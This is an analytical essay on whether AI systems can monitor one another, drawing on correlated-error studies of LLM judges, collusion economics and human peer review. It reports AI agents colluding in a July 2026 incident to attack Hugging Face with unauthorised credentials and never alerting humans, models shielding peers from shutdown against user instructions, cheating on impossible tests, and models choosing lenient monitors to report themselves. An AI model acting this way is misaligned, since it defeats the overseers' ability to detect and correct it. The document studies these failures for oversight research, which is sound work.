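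Giving strong and weak agents equal votes would substantially reduce accuracy. By simple majority, one strong agent and four weak ones would be right only 80% of the time, while three independent strong agents, each 95% accurate, would be right 99.3% of the time. Adding two strong agents to the first therefore helps far more than adding four weak ones.

The rule requires the principal to know how accurate each agent is, which takes some trusted reports. One weight per agent is also too crude when expertise overlaps. If a weak agent reliably recognises a type of fault that the strong agent misses, it should get most of the weight on that type, but a weight based on its overall accuracy would leave its reports with too little influence.

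Shared errors reduce the value of the extra strong opinions. Suppose two agents answer yes-or-no questions with the same error rate e, and their errors have correlation r. When one is wrong, the other is also wrong with probability

e + r(1 − e).

If each agent's error rate e is 5% and the errors are independent, the second agent disagrees with 95% of the first one's mistakes. If the correlation r between their errors is 0.42, it disagrees with only 55% of them.

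### How often models choose the same wrong answer

Accurate models agree a great deal simply because they are usually right, so a measure of similarity has to allow for that. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from the formula

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Two independent models that each get 90% of true-or-false questions right will agree on 82% of them, since both are right on 81% and both are wrong on 1%. If they agree on 91% instead, the formula gives 0.5. Goel and colleagues' measure, CAPA, also accounts for each model's confidence and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

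They applied it to 130 models' answers to two sets of difficult questions. They sorted the models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same band. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of this trend. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used a simpler measure. They took the multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong and counted how often the models had picked the same wrong answer:

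| Source of answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

In the Hugging Face data, when two models both got a question wrong, sharing a developer raised the rate at which they gave the same answer by 6.6 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by 7.6. Accuracy had a separate effect, and the rate was highest when both models were accurate. One model from Google and another from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

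This measure shows whether two models give the same answer when both are wrong. If their answers differ, the principal at least learns that something needs checking, but if they match, the agreement looks like confirmation. The measure doesn't show how often two models are wrong together, which determines how many mistakes a peer will miss.

Some of the shared "mistakes" may be errors in the answer key, most likely for the best models, as with GPT-6 Astra's physics answers. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked for such errors in a test of 15 small models estimating unfamiliar quantities. An audit flagged 5.5% of the questions as possibly having wrong answers in the key, but removing them changed the models' average error by only about 5%.

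### Does choosing different models help?

Measurements from 2026 suggest that using different models helps, but less than one might hope. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) compared panels of one model run several times, different models from one family, and models from different families. Hossain and colleagues compared judges that picked the better of two answers, including frontier models (the most capable available) and open-weight models (which anyone can download).

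| Study | Pairs compared | Correlation of errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *LLMs as a Jury* | Same model, run again | 0.68 |
| | Different models, same family | 0.52 |
| | Different families | 0.47 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Frontier models, same provider | 0.40 |
| | Frontier models, different providers | 0.42 |
| | Frontier model and open-weight model | 0.07 |

Replacing a copy with a different model clearly reduces the overlap in errors. Among frontier models, however, changing provider made no difference. Among the small models that estimated quantities, two different models also shared fewer errors than two runs of one model, but models from the same family did not share noticeably more errors than models from different families.

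Correlated judges soon stop adding information. If n judges have an average error correlation of r, they provide about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. The six frontier judges that Hossain and colleagues tested had an average correlation of 0.44, which makes them worth about 1.9. Even an unlimited number would be worth only 1/0.44, or about 2.3. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reached a similar figure for nine judges from seven families, which had to decide whether one statement followed from another.

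*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a still higher correlation, 0.77, among forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among people in earlier research. This comparison is less convincing because the human figures come from other questions. An unexpected event also makes all good forecasters wrong in the same direction, so their errors will be correlated even if they reasoned separately.

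In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was correct on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, while the best single model got 90.5%. When models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. These shared errors probably account for much of the majority vote's lower accuracy, since 15 independent voters who were each right just 75% of the time would have reached 98%. Weaker members can also pull an equal vote below its best member, even when errors are independent.

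Weaker models look like a promising source of independence, given the 0.07 correlation between frontier and open-weight judges. If expertise were perfectly nested, the weaker judge would repeat all the stronger one's mistakes, so a judge that was wrong 10% of the time and one that was wrong 30% of the time would have a correlation of about 0.5. A correlation near zero fits overlapping expertise much better. However, a judge that tossed a coin would also have zero correlation with every other judge, so low correlation alone doesn't prove that the weaker judge has any expertise the stronger one lacks.

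Goel and colleagues provide some evidence that a weaker peer can contribute knowledge a stronger one lacks. They trained larger models on labels from smaller ones in 12 pairings and 15 tasks. The larger model improved more on tasks where the two models had made different mistakes, even after accounting for their difference in accuracy. It also learned to answer some questions that the smaller model got right but that a version of the larger model trained on the correct answers got wrong. Some of these successes could be luck, but the overall pattern suggests that the larger models gained knowledge from the smaller ones.

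The principal thus faces a trade-off, because the strong models deserve the most weight but share many of their errors, while the weaker models err more independently but deserve little weight. Diversity helps when the models are comparable. In *LLMs as a Jury*, panels with less correlated errors gained more from agreement, but the gain almost disappeared for equally capable frontier models on hard mathematics and science questions. According to Goel and colleagues, changing the architecture may not be enough to prevent shared errors. Giving monitors different evidence could do more, such as letting one run the code or look up the statute, because the test result or the statute's text doesn't depend on what the models learned in training.

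### Leniency without collusion

Similar peers may also grade each other too generously. In another experiment by Goel and colleagues, nine judges decided whether written answers by 39 models were correct, without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from a small model in its own family, though that model had scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions. It accepted only 67% from a Llama model that had scored 51%.

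The bias extended beyond model families. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. A judge that shares a model's misconception can report honestly and still score the model too highly, so rewarding honest reports would not remove the bias.

### Borrowers who collude

Deliberate protection is a problem of incentives, and economists have calculated its cost in group lending. *Moral Hazard, Collusion and Group Lending* (Laffont and Rey, 2003) models two borrowers who have no money of their own. Each decides whether to work hard, which costs c and raises the chance that their project succeeds from p to P. The bank sees whether each project succeeds but not how hard either borrower worked.

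With separate loans, the bank has to let a successful borrower keep at least c/(P − p), or working hard won't pay. After subtracting the cost of the work, the borrower is left with an average surplus of

pc/(P − p).

The bank pays this surplus because of what it doesn't know. If the surplus is too large, the bank turns down projects that would otherwise be worthwhile.

Suppose the borrowers can see each other's effort perfectly. If they can't collude, the bank can ask each one about the other and reward accurate reports, and the surplus falls to zero. If they can collude, both will say that everyone worked hard, so their reports are worthless. The bank's best response is to ignore the reports and pay the borrowers only when both projects succeed. They then have a joint interest in working, and the surplus is

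p²c/(P² − p²),

which is always smaller than with separate loans. Group lending therefore survives perfect collusion, because the bank pays for results that the borrowers can't fake.

It works less well if the borrowers can't judge each other's effort. Suppose that c is 1, that hard work raises the chance of success from 40% to 80%, and that a partner notices shirking with probability q and never raises a false alarm. Laffont and Rey's formulas give these surpluses:

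| Chance of noticing shirking (q) | Partners can't collude | Partners can collude |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

When q is zero, the group loan is no better than separate loans. When q is 0.05, it is only slightly better, and collusion makes no difference because the partners know too little about each other for their silence to cost the bank anything. Collusion matters most when partners can judge each other well, so a principal with more competent monitors also has more to lose if they collude.

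The cost of monitoring must also be low. Laffont and Rey show that group lending remains worthwhile if the cost of watching the partner, relative to the cost of working, is less than p/P, which is one half in this example. They also assume that the borrowers can enforce their private agreements, for example through a third party. That assumption makes collusion as effective as possible, but it also helps the bank, because borrowers who have agreed to work hard can hold each other to that agreement.

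The bank's remedy would fail if the bank couldn't tell whether a project had succeeded. A principal that learns about quality only from its agents' reports could base their pay only on those reports. Peer prediction may not help, since its scores can favour deceivers once they make up half the group.

### Would strong AI systems act as one?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of the view that advanced AI would probably destroy humanity, argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that setting AI systems against each other stops working once they are capable enough. In Yudkowsky's example, one system designs tiny machines and secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, while another checks the designs and secretly wants paperclips. The designer can commit to sharing the universe with any checker that lets a harmful design through. If the checker can verify this commitment by reasoning about how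 the designer works, it does better by approving the design. The two don't need shared goals or a prior agreement. People can't join such a bargain because they can't reliably verify the reasoning of a superintelligent system.

In *Applying Superintelligence Without Collusion* (2022), Eric Drexler disputes the assumption that several superintelligent systems would inevitably act as one. Whether they collude depends on conditions that developers can influence, including how many systems there are, how much their knowledge and objectives differ, whether they interact repeatedly, and what a system can gain by exposing another. Developers can use many different systems, limit contact between them, and reward those that find faults in the others' work.

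Much of the disagreement is about whether different systems would decide independently. Suppose ten systems can hide a fault only if none of them reports it, and each has a 20% chance of reporting it. If their choices are independent, the fault stays hidden about 11% of the time. If all ten reason the same way and reach the same decision, it stays hidden 80% of the time.

Yudkowsky's argument implies that sufficiently capable systems would see the same advantage in making a deal with one another, however different their goals. Drexler's proposal relies on making such a deal hard to arrange and easy to betray. The evidence of shared errors makes me doubt that buying models from several developers makes them as independent as his proposal requires, though models that make similar mistakes needn't have similar motives. Yudkowsky's bargain requires systems to be able to verify commitments, an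 ability nobody has demonstrated in current systems.

### The July 2026 incident

Current AI agents have already cooperated against their developer's wishes without any such bargain. In July 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test with agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many had been trying to cheat on tasks that were accidentally impossible. Among 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part.

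Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their assignment, but few let this stop them. METR found one that decided not to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another, which had been central to the attack, vetoed a plan to email an outside researcher, and the agent that had proposed the email obeyed. A third avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but kept using credentials it had no right to.

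None of the 1,200 agents alerted a human. A search of the transcripts found only three to six that considered it. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no way to do it and didn't look for one. A few took their concerns to the message board instead, as if the other agents were the proper authority. If each agent had had an independent 1% chance of alerting a human, the probability that none would do so is about six in a million. Either the chance was much lower than 1%, or the agents' decisions were far from independent.

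METR's warning about deception by its AI analysts has a concrete basis, because GPT-5.6 Sol, the model it used to search the transcripts, had also taken part in the incident. This makes the counts of rare events such as objections uncertain, although a successful alert to a human would have been harder to miss.

Whether rewards could break up such a group depends partly on the agents' motives. METR had AI analysts classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. They found that 97 wanted information about how the test was scored or access to the scoring system, and 21 wanted to help their peers or the group (an agent could have several motives). Other agents risked or gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the rest. They may have done this out of loyalty, but many already believed they had little chance of passing, so they may have felt they had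 little to lose. A reward for reporting might have tempted some of them.

The incident supports Yudkowsky's general worry more than his specific argument, because the agents cooperated through ordinary messages and most of them had the same goal. It is also a poor test of Drexler's proposal. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary with the same title as the report that the main model involved was a single internal OpenAI model, with GPT-5.6 Sol responsible for roughly 5% of the activity. Nobody had assigned the agents to watch each other or offered them anything for exposing misconduct. The incident does show that a developer can't count on copies of a model to report each other unprompted, even when they recognise that something is wrong.

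### Reporting and shielding in experiments

Agents can be much more willing to report when they have an obvious place to do it. Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, put 1,260 agents into teams of three and gave each agent a coding task with one faulty test, so no honest solution could pass every test. A fourth teammate, whose messages the researchers had written, either announced that it had cheated, said it had reported the problem honestly, or stayed silent. At the end, every agent wrote a report.

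The cheating teammate confessed openly, so detecting the misconduct took no expertise and the experiment nearly isolates willingness to report. Anthropic's two Claude models mentioned the cheating in about 87 to 97% of their reports, while the other five models, from different developers, did so in 0 to 20%. If there were no false reports, a penalty of about 1.1 times the gain from cheating would deter it at a 90% reporting rate, but the penalty would have to be ten times the gain at a 10% rate.

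The large difference between developers suggests that training affects willingness to report. A principal could use staged confessions like these to choose its monitors, much as Rahman's principal plants faults to keep a monitor alert. But this would test only whether an agent passes on what it has heard, and it might behave differently if the evidence were ambiguous or reporting took some effort.

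Peers also influenced whether the agents themselves cheated. On average, 62.9% cheated when the teammate was silent, 66.2% after it confessed to cheating and 55.7% after it described reporting honestly. Among the agents that cheated, 13.7% claimed that cheating was normal after the teammate confessed, compared with 3.4% when it was silent. Ozer and colleagues found that peers affected only the models that weren't already consistent in cheating or refusing to cheat. One honest agent may therefore improve a group's conduct even if it reports nobody, but probably not by much.

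*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports more worrying results. Eight models, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, learned about their past dealings with another model and then had a task that could lead to its shutdown. Nobody asked them to protect it, but all eight sometimes did, against the user's instructions. They did so more often when the peer had been cooperative, but they protected even peers they recognised as uncooperative. The highest rate was 99%. These results show that a model can shield another without being promised a favour in return.

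Agents are no more eager to report themselves. When Golchin and Wetter (2026) let models choose which monitor to tell about their own misbehaviour, most tended to pick the one that seemed most lenient (*Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models*).

The reporting and shielding experiments used different models and situations, so their rates aren't directly comparable. The results may differ partly because mentioning a confession had no stated consequences for the teammate, whereas the shielding experiment put the peer's survival at stake. Dutta and colleagues' model of surgeons includes a similar reluctance to punish friends. If AI monitors share this reluctance, raising the penalty could weaken deterrence. For example, if doubling the penalty cut the reporting rate from 90% to 40%, the expected penalty would fall from 0.9 to 0.8 times the original penalty.

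## What human peer review shows about the need for an outside authority

Peers who are reluctant to report one another may still behave well if someone outside the group checks the results and imposes penalties. Most human systems of mutual monitoring have such an authority, usually a bank, an employer, an editor or a regulator. The record of these systems gives some idea of how much peers achieve by themselves and what happens when the work is hard to judge.

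### Lending groups without shared liability

Varian's account of the Grameen Bank depends on borrowers losing something when another member defaults. Giné and Karlan (2014), in *Group versus individual liability*, tested how much this matters in two randomised trials with the Green Bank of Caraga in the Philippines. The bank lent to women with small businesses, starting with loans of about $18 to $90. Borrowers belonged to centres that began with 15 to 30 members, and made their payments at weekly meetings. If a borrower defaulted, the other members of her five-person group were liable first, then the whole centre.

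The first trial covered all 169 centres on the island of Leyte. Between August 2004 and May 2005, the bank converted 80 randomly chosen centres to individual liability. Members no longer had to repay one another's loans, and the bank moved the group's savings into members' personal accounts. Everything else stayed the same, including the weekly meetings.

Default did not measurably rise over almost three years. When a loan matured, borrowers still owed an average of only 0.2% of the amount due. Conversion lowered this figure by an estimated 0.1 percentage points, with a margin of error of 0.2. The result is less certain for the share of loans with something overdue 30 days after maturity, which was about 3%. The estimated effect of conversion on this share was 1.1 percentage points, which Giné and Karlan give as a decrease in their text but an increase in their table of results. If it was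 an increase, the margin of error is wide enough for the share to have doubled.

They also looked separately at loans already outstanding at the time of conversion. These borrowers had joined their groups and taken out their loans while still liable for each other, so any rise in default would have come from weaker monitoring or weaker pressure to repay, not from a change in who was borrowing. They found no significant difference in default here either.

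Monitoring did weaken. In a survey in November 2005, members estimated how many payments each of the others had missed in the previous three months. New members were wrong by about 0.65 payments on average, and conversion increased the error by 0.26. Conversion also made them 5.9 percentage points less accurate at predicting who would miss a payment next. They may have known less partly because they no longer had to help cover missed payments. So shared liability gave borrowers a reason to keep track of one another, as Varian and Stiglitz expected, but knowing less about one another had little effect on repayment.

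In *Peer Monitoring and Enforcement*, an earlier version of the research, Karlan and Giné (2008) concluded that banks can monitor and enforce loans as well as peers can. This goes slightly beyond the evidence. The trial removed borrowers' liability for each other's loans, but they still paid in front of one another and might have needed a good reputation to get informal loans later. Default rose among borrowers with weak ties to the rest of the centre, relative to those with strong ties, which could mean that concern for their reputation kept the better-connected borrowers paying.

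The bank also acted as an authority, with staff visiting each business and assessing whether the owner could repay before approving a loan. After conversion, members who left were less likely to have been forced out by their peers and more likely to have been forced out by a bank officer. Officers don't seem to have had more work as a result, since time logs from one week in January 2006 showed no significant increase in the hours they spent on converted centres. Converted centres also attracted more members and were 13.7 percentage points less likely to close, although smaller loans kept total lending about the same.

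The second trial assigned 124 new villages to group liability, individual liability, or group liability for the first loan only. Repayment was similar under all three, but the comparison is less reliable because the officers decided which villages to enter. They opened centres in 27 of the 43 villages assigned to group liability but only 18 of the 40 where it would end after the first loan. Some officers said they were unwilling to lend in particular areas without guarantors, so they may have avoided the villages where group liability would have helped most.

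Shared liability can spread default. Giné and Karlan describe research on what happened in India when a Muslim organisation issued a fatwa that forced Muslims to stop repaying microfinance loans. Borrowers who belonged to several groups tended to default in the groups with more Muslims, where they would have had to cover more of other people's debts. In 80% of groups, either everybody repaid or nobody did.

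These results weaken the claim that peer monitoring explains high repayment, at least where a competent bank is also checking. They are much weaker evidence about unequal expertise. A missed payment is obvious to the bank as well as to the neighbours, so the bank could take over enforcement without learning anything about the borrowers' trades.

### Being seen by a faster colleague

Supermarket cashiers put pressure on one another without any liability. Mas and Moretti (2009), in *Peers at work*, studied a large chain where customers could choose their queue, so a slow cashier left more work for the others. Pay depended little on individual output. They used two years of scanner records to measure how many items each cashier scanned per second and how that rate changed as colleagues began and finished their shifts.

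In Mas and Moretti's 2006 draft, a cashier worked 1.7% faster when the usual speed of the colleagues on duty was 10% higher. *Is productivity contagious?* (World Economic Forum, 2015) gives an estimate of about 1.4 to 1.5% for both the published version of the study and a similar experiment.

When a fast cashier arrived, only the colleagues she could see sped up. If her example had simply inspired people, those who could watch her should have sped up the most. Cashiers also responded more to colleagues who often shared their shifts and so had more chances to show disapproval. Mas and Moretti conclude that cashiers sped up mainly because of social pressure.

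Most of the response came from cashiers who were slower than average. Faster cashiers barely changed their pace, and slower coworkers didn't slow them down. Mas and Moretti estimate that mixing fast and slow cashiers in the best way would let the chain make the same sales with about 124,000 fewer hours of work a year.

This is fairly good evidence that mutual monitoring can work without a formal penalty or a report to anyone in charge, but the effect is modest. On the 2006 estimate, colleagues who were 20% faster would make a cashier only about 3.4% faster. The pressure also mainly affected the less productive workers, whereas scalable oversight needs weaker monitors to influence stronger agents. Cashiers also don't need to be fast themselves to notice that a colleague is slow. The study measured speed, which colleagues can see, rather than mistakes at the till, which they would usually miss.

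### Errors planted in manuscripts

Reviewing a scientific paper takes expertise. Reviewers usually work in the same field as the authors but know less about the particular study, and they see the manuscript rather than the work behind it. The authority is the journal's editor, who chooses the reviewers and decides whether to publish.

To find out how much reviewers notice, Godlee and colleagues (1998) took a paper that a medical journal had accepted, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied mentioned an average of two. Requiring some reviewers to sign their reports made no measurable difference to the number of weaknesses they found, nor did hiding from others who had written the paper.

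Careless reviewers who sign their reviews risk embarrassment, so this result is evidence that laziness was not the main problem. The evidence is weak because signing is only a mild incentive to be careful. Authors may resent signed criticism, but they are unlikely to complain that a reviewer missed their mistakes.

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, ran a larger trial with 607 reviewers for the general medical journal *BMJ*. Each reviewer received three papers containing nine major and five minor planted errors apiece. On the first paper, reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors, or 29%. If they caught deliberate misconduct at the same rate and raised no false alarms, the penalty would have to be about 3.5 times the gain to deter it.

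Journals usually ask more than one reviewer. If three reviewers missed errors independently, together they would find about 64% of the major errors, but shared gaps in knowledge would lower this figure. Reviewers did especially badly on errors about a study's context. They most often caught biased randomisation, a flaw in how the study assigned patients to treatments. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper noticed this flaw, compared with fewer than 40% of those who didn't reject it.

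Between the first and second papers, two of the three groups received training, either face to face or through a self-taught package. The training had only a slight effect. Reviewers found an average of 2.71 major errors in the second paper and 3.0 in the third. ASAPbio, which promotes openness in scientific publishing, summarises an earlier report of the trial as showing that trained reviewers at first found significantly more major errors than the others, but had no clear advantage after six months.

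Other trials of reviewer training have been no more encouraging. Cochrane, which assesses medical evidence, reviewed ten studies and found that training may slightly improve error detection. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four trials with 616 reviewers and found no effect on the overall quality of their reports, though the margin of error was wide. A short course can remind reviewers what to look for, but it probably can't give them the years of experience that help them recognize an odd result.

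A journal's outside authority, the editor, thus depends on the peers for knowledge. An editor can replace a lazy or dishonest reviewer, but may not know which reviewers are missing mistakes. Like the tests of AI monitors, these trials may overstate how often reviewers detect mistakes, since real papers can contain ones that nobody would have thought to plant.

### Humans and an AI reviewing each other's reviews

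In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) doubt that better reviewers can solve this problem, because nobody can verify a judgement about novelty or importance when an editor has to decide. They instead propose limiting what any one reviewer can do, so that the reviewer who writes a criticism does not also decide how much it counts, and somebody else checks the criticism before it influences the outcome.

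They tried this on a single paper that ICLR, a machine-learning conference, had rejected in 2025. The four original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8, on a scale where 5 is just below the acceptance threshold and 6 is just above it. In one half of the study, ChatGPT 5.1 wrote a critique without a score, and four newly recruited researchers used it to rate the paper. In the other half, the model read the original reviews without their scores, gave each the score its text seemed to justify, and looked for flaws in it. An experienced area chair, whose role at such conferences is similar to an editor's, then made the final decision.

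| Who wrote the critique | Who gave the score | Scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four original reviewers | The same reviewers | 3, 6, 6, 8 |
| Four original reviewers | AI | 6, 8, 6, 8 |
| AI | Four new human supervisors | 5, 5, 5, 6 |
| AI | The same AI | 8 |

The model found faults in all four human reviews but none in its own critique. This looks like self-preference, and similar models do tend to be lenient with one another. The 8 it gave its own critique is weaker evidence of this than it appears, because it also gave two of the human reviews an 8 and may give high scores in general.

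The close agreement among the human supervisors is no more conclusive. All four had read the same critique, and Wang and colleagues suggest this may have pulled their scores towards the middle. Only two chose to look at the paper itself. A supervisor who reads only the critique can question what the AI wrote but has almost no chance of noticing a fault the critique left out. The human's expertise is then in effect nested within the AI's, even if the human knows things the AI does not.

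All four supervisors found the task easier than writing an ordinary review. Three thought it improved the quality of their work, and one thought it lowered the quality. The chair rejected the paper, as the conference had, and found the decision neither clearly easier nor clearly harder than usual. Because the study used one paper and had no independent verdict on its quality, it can show that people can carry out the procedure, but not that the procedure catches more errors. The procedure also still needed the chair, because it reveals disagreements without settling them.

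### Auditors and nuclear operators

Two American professions show what can happen when the outside authority is a government regulator or something close to one. In auditing, the large firms reviewed one another from the late 1970s under a programme run by their professional association. Each firm chose and paid its own reviewer. Soon after the energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001, Deloitte & Touche published a favourable review of Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen.

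The two firms had much the same expertise, so a competence gap is an unlikely explanation. Deloitte might have looked at the wrong audits or been reluctant to fail a firm whose peers could one day review Deloitte. In 2002, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect the auditors of listed companies. Twenty years later, the board's inspectors were finding significant deficiencies in about 40% of the audits they examined. They concentrate on risky audits, so this figure doesn't measure what peer reviewers used to miss. But these inspectors don't depend on the firms they inspect for their next contract, so they have less reason to be lenient.

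US nuclear operators are inspected by both their peers and a regulator. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose inspection teams include engineers from other plants. These engineers understand the work, and their employers have good reason to want strict inspections, because a serious accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspects plants separately and can shut them down.

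The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations repeatedly criticised the management of the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in the 1980s, but management didn't change enough. In 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The peer reviewers had recognised that something was wrong but didn't have the power to put it right.

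Auditors needed a regulator with less reason to go easy on them than their peers had, while the nuclear operators' reviewers needed one that could act on their warnings. These individual episodes can't show which system prevents more failures overall. Both regulators could hire people from the profession they inspected, so neither had to work without expertise.

### When specialised enforcers do better

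In *Sustaining Cooperation*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2020) analyse when a group should leave punishment to specialists. Their model has producers, who give something up to contribute to the common good, and enforcers, who can punish producers for contributing too little. Punishing leaves enforcers worse off, so they also need a reason to do it. Without enforcers, the best the group can do is Kandori's contagion, in which one offence leads to a general collapse of cooperation.

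If enforcers can inflict enough harm without losing too much themselves, the group cooperates most when it leaves the punishment of producers entirely to them. The enforcers punish an offender once, as harshly as they are willing to, and then everybody goes back to cooperating. The community disciplines the enforcers. If they fail to punish an offence, producers stop cooperating, and the enforcers lose the benefits they would have shared.

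Having the community punish the offender as well would weaken the enforcers' incentive to punish. Suppose that cooperation is worth 1 to an enforcer in each round, and that the enforcer values each round at 90% of the one before. Future cooperation is then worth 9 in total, so the enforcer will give up as much as 9 to preserve it. If the community also stopped cooperating for three rounds after every offence, the future would be worth only about 6.6 to an enforcer who punished, so the enforcer would give up no more than that to punish.

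When enforcers can't punish severely enough, the group does best by combining punishment with the threat of exclusion. Enforcers still punish first, but the offender must then contribute more than usual for a round, or the others exclude them from the benefits of cooperation.

Specialised enforcement is also less prone than contagion to accidental collapse, because a producer's mistake starts a collapse only if an enforcer also fails to respond properly. If each kind of mistake happened independently in one round out of 100, the chance of a collapse starting in any round would be 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 100 under contagion.

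The Philippine trials fit this theory reasonably well. The bank could see missed payments and refuse further credit, so making the borrowers punish one another as well added little. But "effective" enforcement in the model means the power to punish, not the ability to recognise an offence, and in the basic version everybody observes everything. Acemoglu and Wolitzky extend some of their results to cases where people observe less. One of these extensions holds if, for example, the enforcers are better informed than the producers, whereas a weak judge is less informed than the stronger agents it oversees.

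Even well-informed enforcers would pose a problem if the community were not well informed. Producers discipline an enforcer by reacting when an offence goes unpunished. If they can't recognise the offence, they can't tell an enforcer who ignores it from one who had nothing to punish.

### Differences between human and AI reviewers

The journal trials are probably the closest parallel to AI review, because the reviewers had to judge skilled work before anyone knew how it would turn out. Their low detection rates don't carry over directly, since an AI reviewer may know more, read faster and run the code or calculations it is reviewing. An AI reviewer is also much easier to test, because a developer can give it thousands of papers with planted errors and measure its detection rate for each type of error, while few journals could ask volunteers to review even hundreds. A model also won't lose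 the effects of its training within six months unless its developer changes it.

The cashiers' behaviour is a less reliable guide to how AI agents will behave. The cashiers cared what their colleagues thought and expected to meet them again, whereas an AI agent may work with another only once and keep no memory of it. When AI agents do respond to their peers, they may be influenced for the worse, as in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Being seen by other agents does little to prevent misconduct if those agents approve of it.

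The bank's success carries over best to work with a clear result, such as a program that must pass a reliable test. There, the principal needs peers mainly to find faults that the test doesn't cover. Spot checks suit other work, but only where somebody can supply a trusted report.

The human cases offer little guidance on what to do when nobody understands the work well enough to check it. Bank officers could understand a missed payment, and regulators could recruit auditors and engineers who knew the work. If AI systems become better than every human expert at some task, a regulator won't be able to hire people who match them. The regulator could use another AI system to inspect them, but people would then have to judge whether that system was reporting everything it found.
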